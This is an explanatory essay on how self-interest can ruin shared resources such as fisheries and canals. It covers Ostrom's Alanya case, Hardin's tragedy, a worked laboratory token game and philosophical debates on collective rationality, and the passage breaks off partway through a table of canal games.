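# How self-interest can ruin a shared resource, and how users' own institutions can prevent it

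## What is a common-pool resource, and what is an institution?

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one person takes from it is gone for everybody else. Fishing grounds, groundwater basins, pastures and irrigation canals are the usual examples, but bridges, parking garages and shared computers also qualify. Many scholars and officials used to expect users to ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made that expectation famous in 1968 with his example of a pasture open to all. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, collected cases in which users had made their own rules and kept the resource going. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of a few words, and one of Ostrom's cases illustrates most of them.

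### The fishing ground at Alanya

Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, relying on the work of Fikret Berkes. About a hundred fishers worked there with nets, many of them in boats of two or three people. In the early 1970s the fishery was in a bad way. Some spots were much better than others, the fishers competed and at times fought for them, and no crew could tell what a day's work would bring. Members of the local cooperative, to which half the fishers belonged, began to experiment with ways of allotting the spots. After more than a decade of trial and error the rules were these:

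- Every September the fishers listed everyone with a licence, inside or outside the cooperative. They also listed the usable sites by name, far enough apart that a net at one did not block the fish from the next.
- The fishers drew lots for their starting sites.
- From September to January each fisher moved one site east every day, and from January to May one site west. The fish migrated along the coast and turned back in midseason, so the rotation gave everyone an equal chance at them.

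The fishers endorsed the list of sites and left it with the mayor and the local gendarme, who did not enforce it. The SES Library's *Alanya coastal fisheries*, a case file at Arizona State University, adds that a master fisherman compiled the lists, though it is not clear how he got the job. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site arrived early and would find any intruder there, and the other fishers supported him because their own turns were coming. There were few breaches, and the fishers dealt with them at the coffeehouse.

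In the next chapter of the book, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom separates the resource system (here the fishing ground) from the resource units (the fish). The system is a stock that produces a flow of units. A renewable resource lasts if, on average, people take units out no faster than nature replaces them. Taking units out is called appropriation, and anyone who does it is an appropriator, whether a fisher, a herder or a commuter on a crowded bridge. Provision is the work or money needed to build and maintain the system. Unlike the sea off Alanya, a canal has to be built, and people must then clear its silt and mend its gates. Those who pay for a canal need not be the ones who maintain it, since a government may finance one and leave the upkeep to farmers.

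### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods by two attributes. Exclusion is how hard it is to keep out people who have not paid or have no right to be there. Subtractability is whether one person's use leaves less for the next. Cole and McGinnis trace the development of this classification in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*. Paul Samuelson distinguished private from public goods in 1954, and James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. In 1977, Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent added common-pool resources, the remaining combination of the two attributes. The Ostroms also treated both attributes as matters of degree.

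| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion is hard** | Common-pool resources: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public goods: a weather forecast, national defence |
| **Exclusion is easy** | Private goods: food, clothing, a car | Toll or club goods: a theatre, a private club |

The political scientist Margaret McKean, in a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, classes fish as private goods and the fishery as a common-pool good. This follows from the difference between a resource's units, here the fish, and the system that supplies them, here the fishery. Once caught, a fish belongs to the boat that caught it, so the problem is with the fish still in the water.

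A common-pool resource shares one trait with public goods and another with private goods, and each causes a problem. Because it is hard to exclude people, a farmer who never helps clean an irrigation canal still gets water from it, and is tempted to leave the work to others. Public goods such as weather forecasts suffer from the same free riding. But reading a forecast does not use it up, whereas water put on one field is no longer available for another. In that respect the water is like a private good, and too many users cause crowding and overuse. Heavy use of a bridge causes congestion and, in the worst case, structural damage. Heavy use of a fishery or a forest can destroy its capacity to produce next year's fish or timber. The two problems also reinforce each other, since people who think the water goes to the wrong fields have little reason to help clean the canal.

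Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, object that scholars usually treat the table's two attributes as fixed and intrinsic to a good. The objection is particularly strong for exclusion. A cheap fence, or a tracking device on every boat, can make exclusion easier and so move a resource some way down the table without changing the grass or the fish. The cells are therefore best read as describing a resource under a given technology.

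### The resource and its owner

The same common-pool resource can fall under any of four property arrangements. A lake, for example, is under open access if nobody has the right to keep anyone out or to limit the catch. It is common property if the villages on the shore form a group that can turn strangers away and regulate its own members. It is private property if a single family owns it, and state property if a ministry owns it and issues permits.

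Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, complain that economists applied the term "common-property resource" to resources owned by a government, by a community or by nobody. This confusion has done practical harm. Ostrom cites studies of Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments nationalised forests on the theory that villagers could not look after them, although some of those villages had regulated their forests for generations. The new agencies could not employ enough foresters to enforce their regulations, and paid them so badly that they commonly took bribes to supplement their wages. The forests, once common property, now legally belonged to the state but had become open access in practice.

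Four labels are too coarse for many real cases, so Schlager and Ostrom divide ownership into five rights. They also name the positions people hold, depending on which of these rights they have. In the table below, each position also includes the rights in the rows above it.

| Right | What the holder may do | Position that adds this right |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the resource | Authorised user |
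| Withdrawal | Take its products, such as fish or water | Authorised user |
| Management | Regulate use and make improvements | Claimant |
| Exclusion | Decide who may enter, and how that right may pass to others | Proprietor |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | Owner |

Alaska's salmon and herring fishers are authorised users. They can sell their permits, but others decide how many permits exist and set the fishing rules. The crews on Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, are claimants. They have agreed where each may set its net but have no authority to keep newcomers away. Members of a lobster cooperative in Ascension Bay, Mexico, count as owners because they can sell their individual patches of seabed to one another.

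Proprietors can manage a resource and exclude others from it, but they cannot sell or lease these rights. For example, the Turkish state leases the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon to a fishers' cooperative, which admits only people who have lived in one of three adjacent villages for at least six months and have no wage job. Its members patrol the boundary, and in 1983 they caught three outside boats. Schlager and Ostrom find that proprietors often have enough incentive to make long-term investments, because they can keep other people from reaping the benefit, although many economists held that without a right to sell there is no real property and hence little reason to invest.

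### Appropriation problems and provision problems

With Roy Gardner and James Walker, Ostrom sorts the problems of sharing a resource into two classes. Appropriation problems concern the flow of units from the resource and how to divide a given quantity of them. One such problem is what economists call rent dissipation. In a fishery, this happens when too many boats, or boats with too much gear, chase the same catch until additional effort costs more than it brings in, and the value of the fishery is spent on fuel and nets. Another is how to assign places and times, which was the main problem at Alanya.

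Provision problems concern the stock over time. Someone has to build and maintain the canal, and someone has to limit withdrawals to what the resource can sustain. Overfishing is therefore a provision problem for later years as well as an appropriation problem this year.

On an irrigation canal, farmers near the head can take more water than farmers at the tail. If one farmer mends a broken gate, the repair affects everyone who irrigates from the canal, including those who did not help. On some canals, a head-end farmer can greatly help those downstream by taking less water, with little harm to his own crop. On others, the excess water would have reached them anyway, so taking less adds nothing to the total harvest. Farmers learn which kind of canal they have mostly by trial and error.

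### Social dilemmas

In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff from the selfish choice ("defecting") than from the cooperative one, whatever the others do, but everyone gets a higher payoff if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of his examples, the city of Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car more or less made no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident was better off driving. But if everyone drove, they would all be worse off than if everyone left their cars at home.

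In a group of N people, let C(m) be what one person gets from cooperating when m of the others cooperate, and D(m) what the same person gets from defecting. The group faces a social dilemma when D(m) > C(m) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and C(N − 1) > D(0).

Suppose that two farmers share a canal. A day of cleaning costs the farmer who does it 3 and brings extra water worth 2 to each of them. If both clean, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. If only one cleans, that farmer loses 1 and the idle neighbour gains 2. If neither cleans, both get 0. Three terms from game theory describe the situation:

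- A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for you no matter what the others do. Here it is to stay at home: 2 is better than 1 if the neighbour cleans, and 0 is better than −1 if he does not.
- A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single participant gains by changing only their own. Here it is that both stay at home.
- A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from no cleaning to joint cleaning is one, since both farmers go from 0 to 1. Neither can bring it about alone.

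In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and colleagues (2002) describe the same dilemma. If one user holds back while the neighbours do not, the resource collapses anyway, and that user has also given up a share of it.

Some quarrels over a common-pool resource take a different form. Suppose two boats fish at Alanya, where one site is worth 10 a day and another 6, and boats at the same site split the catch evenly. A boat does better at the poor site if the other takes the good one (6 against 5), and better at the good site if the other takes the poor one (10 against 3). Neither boat has a dominant strategy, and the game has two Nash equilibria, which differ only in which boat gets the good site. Neither equilibrium wastes any fish, but the crews fight over which one they will have, and a lottery with a daily rotation settles that. Ostrom reports that a formal analysis found an "assignment"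 game of this type at Alanya. She warns against treating every shared resource as a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of Dawes's problem.

### Institutions as rules in use

Ostrom uses "institution" to mean a group's working rules rather than an organisation. These are the rules the group actually uses to settle who may make decisions, what each member may, must or must not do, and what the consequences are. A rule counts only if most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to monitor and penalise breaches. The rotation at Alanya was therefore an institution, but a fishing statute that nobody enforces is not. Working rules may match the formal law, fill its gaps or contradict it.

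The rules come in three levels, and each level fixes how people can change the one above it in this list:

- Operational rules govern daily use: who fishes at which site today, who keeps watch, what a cheat has to pay.
- Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. The place where they do it can be a legislature, a cooperative's meeting or a coffeehouse.
- Constitutional-choice rules settle who may take part in that rule-making, and by what procedure the group draws up its collective-choice rules. For Alanya the nearest thing was the national legislation that gave cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements".

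The deeper the level, the harder its rules usually are to change. This stability is useful because people can plan only if they know roughly what the rules will be next season. An institution is self-organising when the people who live under its rules also make, change and enforce most of them. Ostrom's design principles, the regularities she found in long-lived resource institutions, come largely from such cases. Users who have no say above the operational level can only do their best within rules that someone else has set. Alanya's fishers could revise their own rules, and they spent a decade doing so before the rotation worked.

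## Why can sensible individual choices ruin a shared resource?

A fisher who lands one more fish keeps all of it, while everyone fishing there shares the loss to the stock. Each fisher, even one who understands the problem, therefore has a reason to keep fishing after the group would do better to stop. "Ruin" here can mean that users waste the profit the resource could have given them, or that they destroy the resource itself. Wasted profit is much easier to derive from these incentives than destruction is.

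### Aristotle, Gordon and Olson

Aristotle remarks in the *Politics* that what the most people share gets the least care, because people think mainly of what is their own. He was arguing against Plato's proposal that the guardians of an ideal city hold wives, children and property in common. His remark is about neglect, so it fits the problem of provision, such as getting a shared canal cleaned, better than the problem of overuse.

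The economist H. Scott Gordon argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means what remains of the catch's value after paying for boats, fuel and the crews' time.

If ten boats each catch fish worth 100 a day and cost 50 a day to run, an eleventh boat might lower the average catch to 94. The newcomer would still clear 44, so joining makes sense. But the total catch would rise by only 34, from 1,000 to 1,034, while total costs would rise by 50. A single owner of the fishing ground would turn the eleventh boat away. With nobody to do this, boats keep joining until the average catch is worth 50 and the fishery earns nothing above its costs. Gordon's term "common property" refers to what later writers call open access.

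Mancur Olson, also an economist, asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) when the members of a group will pay for something that benefits all of them. Suppose a canal repair costs 100 and brings benefits of 1,000, spread evenly. In a group of five, each member gets 200 from the repair, so any one of them would rather pay the whole bill than go without. In a group of fifty, each gets only 20, so nobody will pay the whole bill, even though the repair is worth ten times its cost. In a large group, one missing contribution also goes unnoticed. Olson concluded that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest unless someone coerces the members or offers contributors a private reward, such as insurance available only to union members.

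### Hardin's herdsmen

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the problem its usual name. His main worry was human population growth, and he took the pasture from an 1833 pamphlet by the economist William Forster Lloyd. The argument runs as follows:

1. The pasture is open to all, and nobody limits how many cattle a herdsman keeps on it.
2. The land can feed only so many animals. Wars, poaching and disease once kept the herds below that number, but in a stable society they no longer do.
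3. Each herdsman tries to maximise his own gain.
4. The owner of an additional animal gets all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin puts at nearly +1.
5. All the herdsmen share the damage from the overgrazing it causes, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1.
6. It therefore pays each herdsman to add an animal, and then another. They all reason this way, and together they ruin the pasture.

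Steps 4 and 5 need a small correction. If an animal brings its owner 1 and does total damage of 1, the group breaks even and there is no tragedy. The total damage has to be greater than 1, while each herdsman's share of it stays below 1. With ten herdsmen and damage of 4, for example, the owner gains 1 and bears 0.4 of the damage, for a net gain of 0.6, while the group loses 3.

The premises also don't fully support step 6. Hardin wrote that each man is compelled to increase his herd "without limit". But cattle on a crowded pasture are thin and sell for less, so at some point adding another animal is no longer profitable even for its owner. Whether the herdsmen reach that point before the grass is gone depends on figures that Hardin didn't give.

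He applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who discharges waste into a river bears only part of the harm, and that part is less than the cost of treating the waste.

Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay widely influential but conceptually flawed. Hardin traced the problem to people exercising free will in a world of limited carrying capacity, whereas Gordon and other economists before him had analysed it in terms of property rights. The criticism is persuasive, because a limited pasture does not lead to tragedy when one rancher owns it outright.

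### The token game

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker turned Gordon's fishery into a laboratory game. In the game described in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999), eight players each receive 10 tokens a round, or 25 in another version, and divide them between two uses. A token placed outside the shared resource earns a fixed 5 cents, like an hour's wage at a local factory. If the players place a total of X tokens in the resource, those tokens yield 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players split in proportion to the tokens they put in. Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett (2000) used the same parameters when they rebuilt the game with software agents in *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents*.

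Dividing the yield by X gives a return of 23 − 0.25X cents for each token in the resource. That token could have earned 5 cents outside, so its surplus is 18 − 0.25X. The whole group's surplus is then

S(X) = X(18 − 0.25X).

A player who puts in x tokens while the other seven put in Y between them gets a surplus of

s(x) = x(18 − 0.25(Y + x)).

Three totals follow from these two formulas.

- The group does best where the slope of S, 18 − 0.5X, is zero. That gives X = 36, or 4.5 tokens each, which in whole tokens means that half the players put in 4 and half put in 5. The surplus is 36 × 9 = 324 cents.
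- A single player does best where the slope of s, 18 − 0.25Y − 0.5x, is zero, so x = 36 − Y/2. If all eight choose the same number, Y = 7x and therefore x = 36 − 3.5x, which gives x = 8. This is the Nash equilibrium. The total is 64 tokens and the surplus is 64 × 2 = 128 cents.
- If outsiders may join freely, tokens keep arriving as long as each earns more than 5 cents. They stop when 18 − 0.25X = 0, at X = 72. The surplus is zero, which is Gordon's result.

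| Situation | Tokens in the resource | Yield (cents) | Surplus per token | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group optimum | 36 | 504 | 9 | 324 |
| Nash equilibrium, eight players | 64 | 448 | 2 | 128 |
| Open access | 72 | 360 | 0 | 0 |

At the equilibrium, the players keep 128 of a possible 324 cents, or about 40 per cent. They put 28 more tokens into the resource than at the optimum and get 56 cents less out of it. Those 28 tokens would also have earned 140 cents outside, which brings the total loss to 196 cents. In the 10-token version, each player earns 66 cents a round instead of 91.

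When all eight players put in 8 tokens each, none of them can gain by changing their own number. A player who moves to 7 or 9 has a surplus of 15.75 cents instead of 16. At the optimum of 4.5 tokens each, however, a player can gain by putting in more. If one player puts in 20, which is possible only in the 25-token version, that player's surplus rises from 40.5 cents to 102.5, while each of the other players' surpluses falls to about 23.

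The full game has no dominant strategy, since the best number of tokens to put in depends on what the others put in. But if the players had to choose between 4.5 and 8 tokens, the game would meet Dawes's definition of a social dilemma. Each player would earn more by choosing 8 whatever the others did, but all eight players would be better off if everyone chose 4.5.

### The cost that each user puts on the rest

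Every additional token lowers the return on each token already in the resource by a quarter of a cent. The player who adds it bears this loss only on their own tokens. The other players together lose 0.25 × (X − x) cents, where X is the total number of tokens in the resource and x is the number belonging to that player. Economists call such a loss to third parties an external cost.

At the optimum of 36 tokens, a player who puts in slightly more gains at a rate of 7.875 cents per token, and the other seven together lose at the same rate. The group as a whole breaks even, which is why 36 is the best total. At 64 tokens, a player who withdrew one token would lose a quarter of a cent, and the other seven would gain 14 cents between them. Nobody withdraws it, because the 14 cents go to other people.

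The more users there are, the smaller the share of the damage each one bears. For n players, the equilibrium condition becomes x = 36 − (n − 1)x/2, so each puts in 72/(n + 1) tokens. The total surplus is then 1,296n/(n + 1)². The best possible surplus is 324, so the group keeps a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of it.

| Users | Tokens in the resource | Surplus (cents) | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
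| 1 | 36 | 324 | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 288 | 89% |
| 8 | 64 | 128 | 40% |
| 20 | 68.6 | 59 | 18% |
| 100 | 71.3 | 13 | 4% |

A sole user wastes nothing, and a hundred users waste almost as much as open access would, even though no outsider can join them. The formula does not depend on the numbers in the token game. Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, study a resource of size 1 in which each user's payoff is the amount they take multiplied by the amount left after everyone has taken their share. The users' equilibrium payoffs add up to n/(n + 1)², and the best possible total is 1/4, which gives the same ratio.

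The table resembles Olson's conclusion about large groups, but the mechanism is different because the hundred players take too much, while Olson's fifty farmers fail to pay for something. The table also keeps the resource the same size as the number of users grows, whereas a hundred boats on an ocean may do each other less harm than eight on a pond.

### When the resource has to grow back

The token game resets every round, so players can waste money but cannot use anything up. In a fishery or forest, however, the number of fish or trees people leave determines how many there will be next time.

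Consider a stock of 100 units that doubles after each harvest, up to a ceiling of 100. Five users who take 10 each leave 50, which grows back to 100, and they can continue forever. If they take 12 each, this happens:

| Round | Stock at the start | Harvest | Left over | Stock after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The users collect 160 units in three rounds. Moderate harvesting would have given them 150 by then, so overharvesting has gained them 10 units, or 2 each. By the end of the fourth round, moderate harvesting would have given them 200 units, but they still have 160.

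One greedy user is enough to cause this. If four users keep to 10 and one takes 12, the stock at the start of each round goes from 100 to 96, 88, 72 and 40, and the fifth harvest empties it. The drop doubles each time, from 4 units to 8, 16 and 32, because a stock that is one unit smaller after the harvest is two units smaller after regrowth. Early on, the damage is easy to repair. After one harvest of 60, the stock regrows to 80, and one round in which the users take 6 each would restore it to 100.

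A self-interested user takes fish now because the other users would share the benefit of leaving them. Suppose one round remains after this one, and the five users will then split whatever they find equally. A unit left in the water now becomes two units next round, but the user who left it gets only two fifths of a unit, compared with a whole unit from taking it today. A sole owner would get both units and so would leave the fish alone. Spreading losses across users, which causes overcrowding in the token game, therefore also discourages saving.

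Even so, a model with regrowth need not end in collapse. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models several players who choose how fast to extract from a resource that changes over time. In the symmetric equilibrium, they always extract something, but never enough to destroy the resource. Self-interest reliably leads to overuse in such models, but whether the resource collapses depends on how fast it grows, how many people share it and how far ahead they look.

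### What the argument assumes

The equilibrium of 8 tokens each follows from several assumptions, and some of them do a great deal of work.

- The players can neither shut anyone out nor change the rules. Free entry takes the surplus down to zero, and a fixed group of eight keeps 40 per cent. In neither case can the players do what the fishers of Alanya did and draw up a rotation.
- No agreement is binding. All eight could promise to put in 4.5 tokens, but each would then gain by breaking the promise. Theorists call such promises "cheap talk" and expect them to make no difference.
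- The players care only about their own material payoffs. If each of them valued a cent in another player's pocket at just a tenth of a cent in their own, they would put in about 7.4 tokens each and keep 58 per cent of the best surplus instead of 40.
- They ignore later rounds, or know which round is the last. In a known last round there is nothing to gain by restraint, so everyone puts in 8 tokens. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Ostrom gives 8 tokens in every round as the prediction for a game with a fixed end.
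- They know how the yield depends on the total, and can work out their best reply.

Gilles and colleagues relax the assumption about agreements by letting some users form a coalition that commits to a joint harvest before the others choose. With eight users, a coalition of five is stable: no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the token game, the five members would put in 36 tokens between them and the three outsiders would respond with 9 each, for a total of 63. The group's surplus would rise from 128 cents to about 142. Each member would earn 16.2 cents instead of 16, and each outsider 20.25. The improvement here is modest and goes mostly to the outsiders, although Gilles and colleagues describe partial cooperation as a significant improvement.

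Ostrom accepts the fully rational, purely selfish player as a benchmark, and finds that people behave much like this in simple settings that reward such players and eliminate others. She objects to basing policy on the assumption that all resource users are like that. In her own laboratory experiments, players did much better than the equilibrium once they could talk face to face.

### Hardin's "unmanaged" commons

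Thirty years after the essay, Hardin reviewed his critics' objections in an article that The Garrett Hardin Society has put online, and wrote that his biggest mistake was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". With that word added, his argument applies to open-access resources but not to a pasture whose owners, whether one family or a whole village, keep strangers out and limit their own herds.

He conceded little else. In an encyclopedia entry for the economics site Econlib, Hardin still maintained that an unmanaged commons inevitably ends in ruin if wealth is limited and desires are unlimited. He described two stages: one selfish user gains at the expense of the others, and then some of the others, seeing that they are losing out, stop holding back. The token game suggests that the second stage does more harm. When one player goes from 4.5 tokens to 20 and the rest don't change, the group's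 surplus falls from 324 cents to 264. When everyone else gives up restraint as well, it falls to 128.

In 1968, Hardin proposed a remedy of "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and his examples were taxes, parking meters and traffic fines. The rotation at Alanya also fits that description, although the fishers drew it up and enforced it themselves.

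## Is anyone being irrational when a commons collapses?

The eight players in the token game waste most of the surplus they could have had, yet none of them has made a mistake. People often call such an outcome collectively irrational, which can mean any of the following:

- Every member is worse off than necessary, because there was another outcome that all of them would have preferred.
- The group has failed as an agent, in the way that a person fails who wants one thing and does another.
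- The theory of rational choice is wrong. If following it leaves everybody worse off, then the people who followed it were not rational after all.

That every member is worse off than necessary is a matter of arithmetic. The other two claims are controversial.

### Can a group be irrational?

When rational people each do as well as they can for themselves, they may not do as well as they can as a group. The philosopher David Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, credits Mancur Olson with exposing the fallacy of assuming that they will, and illustrates it with ten people who can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good. Every unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If they all pay, each gets $10 of benefit for $5. But each is $4 better off not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody pays.

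Calling the group itself irrational assumes that it has preferences and makes choices. Robert Nozick denied that a society chooses anything, according to a review of Amartya Sen's work in The New York Review of Books. Even when every member has a clear ranking, the group may have none. Suppose three fishers are considering a quota, a closed season and a limit on gear. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the closed season, then the gear limit, then the quota. The third prefers the gear limit, then the quota, then the closed season. Two of the three prefer the quota to the closed season, two prefer the closed season to the gear limit, and two prefer the gear limit to the quota.

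In a collapsing fishery, everyone prefers restraint by all to ruin, but the users usually lack a way to choose it together. The cooperative at Alanya could hold a meeting and draw lots, while crews from a dozen countries with no shared organization cannot. Calling those crews irrational as a group adds little to saying that each is worse off than necessary.

### Parfit on self-defeating theories

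In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considers whether such cases refute the Self-interest Theory, according to which it is rational for each person to do whatever will be best for himself. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two people separately about a joint crime. If both confess, each gets 10 years, and if both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Confessing saves each prisoner two years whatever the other does, so both confess, and each serves 10 years instead of the 2 he would have served if both had stayed silent.

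Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person will achieve their aims under the theory less well than if nobody had followed it. The Self-interest Theory is self-defeating in this sense. But it cannot be directly *individually* self-defeating, because a person who does what is best for himself does not make things worse for himself, and the harm he suffers comes from what the others do.

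A group of fishers who all hold back can end up richer than a group who each follow self-interest. The restrained fishers might tell the others, "You think us irrational, but we do better than you, even in your own terms." Parfit answers that they do better as a group, but each does worse than he could, since any one of them would have earned more by fishing harder. The Self-interest Theory is about what each person should do, so it does not fail in its own terms when everyone follows it and everyone loses.

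He adds that self-interested people choosing a code for everyone to follow would choose some form of morality rather than the Self-interest Theory. A fisher can therefore take all he can and still vote for a catch limit without contradicting himself. People don't need to become less selfish to have a reason to want rules.

*Parfit's P* quotes Parfit's conclusion that we should reject the Self-interest Theory, but he needs further arguments to reach it. One concerns time: under the theory, I have reason to care about aims I will have in twenty years, though they are not mine now, but no reason to care about yours. It is hard to defend both claims at once.

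### Parents have the same problem

Parfit shows that these dilemmas are not rare, even though few people care only about themselves, because people acting for their children can face them too. Suppose that poor fishers are trying to feed their children from a declining stock. Each can feed his own children slightly better by catching more, whatever the others do, but if all of them catch more, all the children go hungrier.

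In his most extreme case, two strangers who cannot communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of his own or three of the other's. Each saves one of his own, so two children live when six could have.

Parfit judges ordinary morality more harshly than self-interest here. Most people think of a morality as an answer to how we should all act, so it is a serious fault if everyone's following it defeats everyone's moral aims. He revises ordinary morality so that each parent should contribute to a public good if enough others will. "Enough" is the smallest number of contributors at which their children are better off than if nobody had contributed. With Gauthier's figures that number is six, because each payer then receives $6 for $5. The four who don't pay also receive $6. A payer would still gain $4 by dropping out, so Parfit needs a moral rule and cannot rely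 on parents' love for their children.

Complete selflessness doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two people can each give the other something worth 2 or keep something worth 3. If each cares only about the other, both give, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. In *The problem of social order*, Van de Rijt and Macy (2009) reviewed the research on social dilemmas and concluded that the problem comes from people choosing separately when their results depend on one another, not from egoism.

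### Gauthier: become someone who cooperates

Gauthier disagrees with Parfit and thinks that self-interest does fail the individual. He accepts that a loss to the group does not prove this, since assuming so would be Olson's fallacy in reverse. His argument is about what sort of person it is in our interest to be.

In one game, two players each show heads or tails. Two heads earn them $2 each and two tails $1 each. If they differ, the one showing tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Tails is the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose the players can read each other's dispositions. An egoist always ends up with $1, because nobody shows him heads. A conditional cooperator, who shows heads only to people she expects to do the same, gets $2 from others like her and $1 from egoists. An egoist who could choose his disposition would therefore become a conditional cooperator, even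 if he were going to play only once. He would then really show heads to other conditional cooperators, although tails would pay him more. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier calls this disposition constrained maximisation.

Whether it is better to be a cooperator than an egoist depends heavily on how well people can tell the two apart. Suppose half the population are cooperators who always recognise each other but sometimes mistake an egoist for a cooperator. Being a cooperator is then better only if they make this mistake in fewer than one in six of their meetings with egoists. If only a tenth of the population are cooperators, the limit is about one in 38. Gauthier accepts that the real advantage depends on such facts. He also considers the objection that pretending to be a cooperator would be better still, and replies that others may see through the pretence or that keeping it up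 may be too much of a strain.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) grants for the sake of argument that people cannot hide their dispositions, but still rejects the conclusion. He argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Suppose you share a desert island with someone who threatens to set off a bomb whenever you disobey. You make yourself someone who ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, your companion threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. Although it made sense to become someone who ignores threats, it would be mad to ignore this one.

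Catch limits raise the same difficulty. A fisher may gain from being trustworthy while the crews are negotiating a limit, but once they have agreed, he would gain by breaking it on a night when nobody can see him. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a separate problem, which is that Gauthier's argument arguably works only for one rational newcomer among people who simply follow rules, and not for a population in which everyone chooses strategically. Gauthier has a good case that people let the honest into agreements and shut out the dishonest, but he has not shown that keeping such an agreement is always in one's interest.

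### Sen: people act on commitments

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticises the assumption that everyone acts only from self-interest. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) traces this assumption to the economist Francis Edgeworth, Sen's chosen target. Sen separates sympathy from commitment. A fisher acts from sympathy if he holds back because seeing his neighbours' empty nets makes him miserable, so he is still looking after his own welfare. He acts from commitment if he would be happier with the extra fish but holds back because he thinks taking them is wrong.

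An economist could reply that the fisher must want to do the right thing more than he wants the fish, so he is maximising after all. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, answers that people can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. This makes restraint reasonable, but it raises the question of why it is rational for the fisher to follow a rule that serves none of his goals. If the answer is that he has made following the rule one of his goals, then he is still maximising, as the economist claimed.

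A commitment to restraint by a few people does little for the resource unless it leads the rest to hold back too. If one player in the token game kept to 4.5 tokens while the other seven went on maximising their own earnings, that player would earn about 9.5 cents instead of 16. The total would fall only from 64 tokens to 63.6, because the others would put in more.

### Team reasoning: what should we do?

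Suppose two boat crews can haul a large net only if both go to the same fishing ground. Each crew gets 10 if both go north, 1 if both go south, and nothing if they separate. Obviously both should go north, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why, because going north is best for each crew only if it expects the other to go north. Both going south is also a Nash equilibrium.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory of team reasoning that deals with this case. Each skipper asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will do?", finds the best combination of actions and does his own part in it. The same reasoning leads both players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. For Bacharach, people reason this way when they come to see themselves as members of a group. In Sugden's *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), a person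 acts as a team member only if assured that the others have endorsed the same principle. Sugden's version suits a shared resource better, since no one has to hold back while the rest keep taking.

The two games differ, however, because a skipper who expects the other to go north gains nothing by going south, while a prisoner who expects the other to stay silent gains by confessing. The prisoner can agree that *we* should stay silent and still ask what *I* should do. Team reasoning describes the way many people think, but it gives them no self-interested reason to think that way. It also leaves open who "we" are. The crews of one village may reason as a team and decide to empty the bay before the next village does.

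### Three versions of the same canal

The contest for fishing sites at Alanya was not a prisoner's dilemma, and work on a shared canal need not be one either. In the earlier example of two farmers who share a canal, a day's work lowers the worker's payoff by 3, and which game the farmers are in depends on what the work achieves. In the tables below, you are one of the farmers. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your neighbour's.

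**Prisoner's dilemma.** Each day's work brings water worth 2 to both farmers, as in the original example.

| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **You work** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **You stay home** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

**Assurance.** A fallen gate blocks the canal, and it takes two people to lift it. If both work, each gets water worth 5. One person working alone achieves nothing.

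| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **You work** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **You stay home** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

In **Chicken**, one farmer can clear the blockage in a day, which brings each farmer water worth 5. If both turn up, they finish in half the time, and the work subtracts 1.5 from each one's payoff. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

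| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
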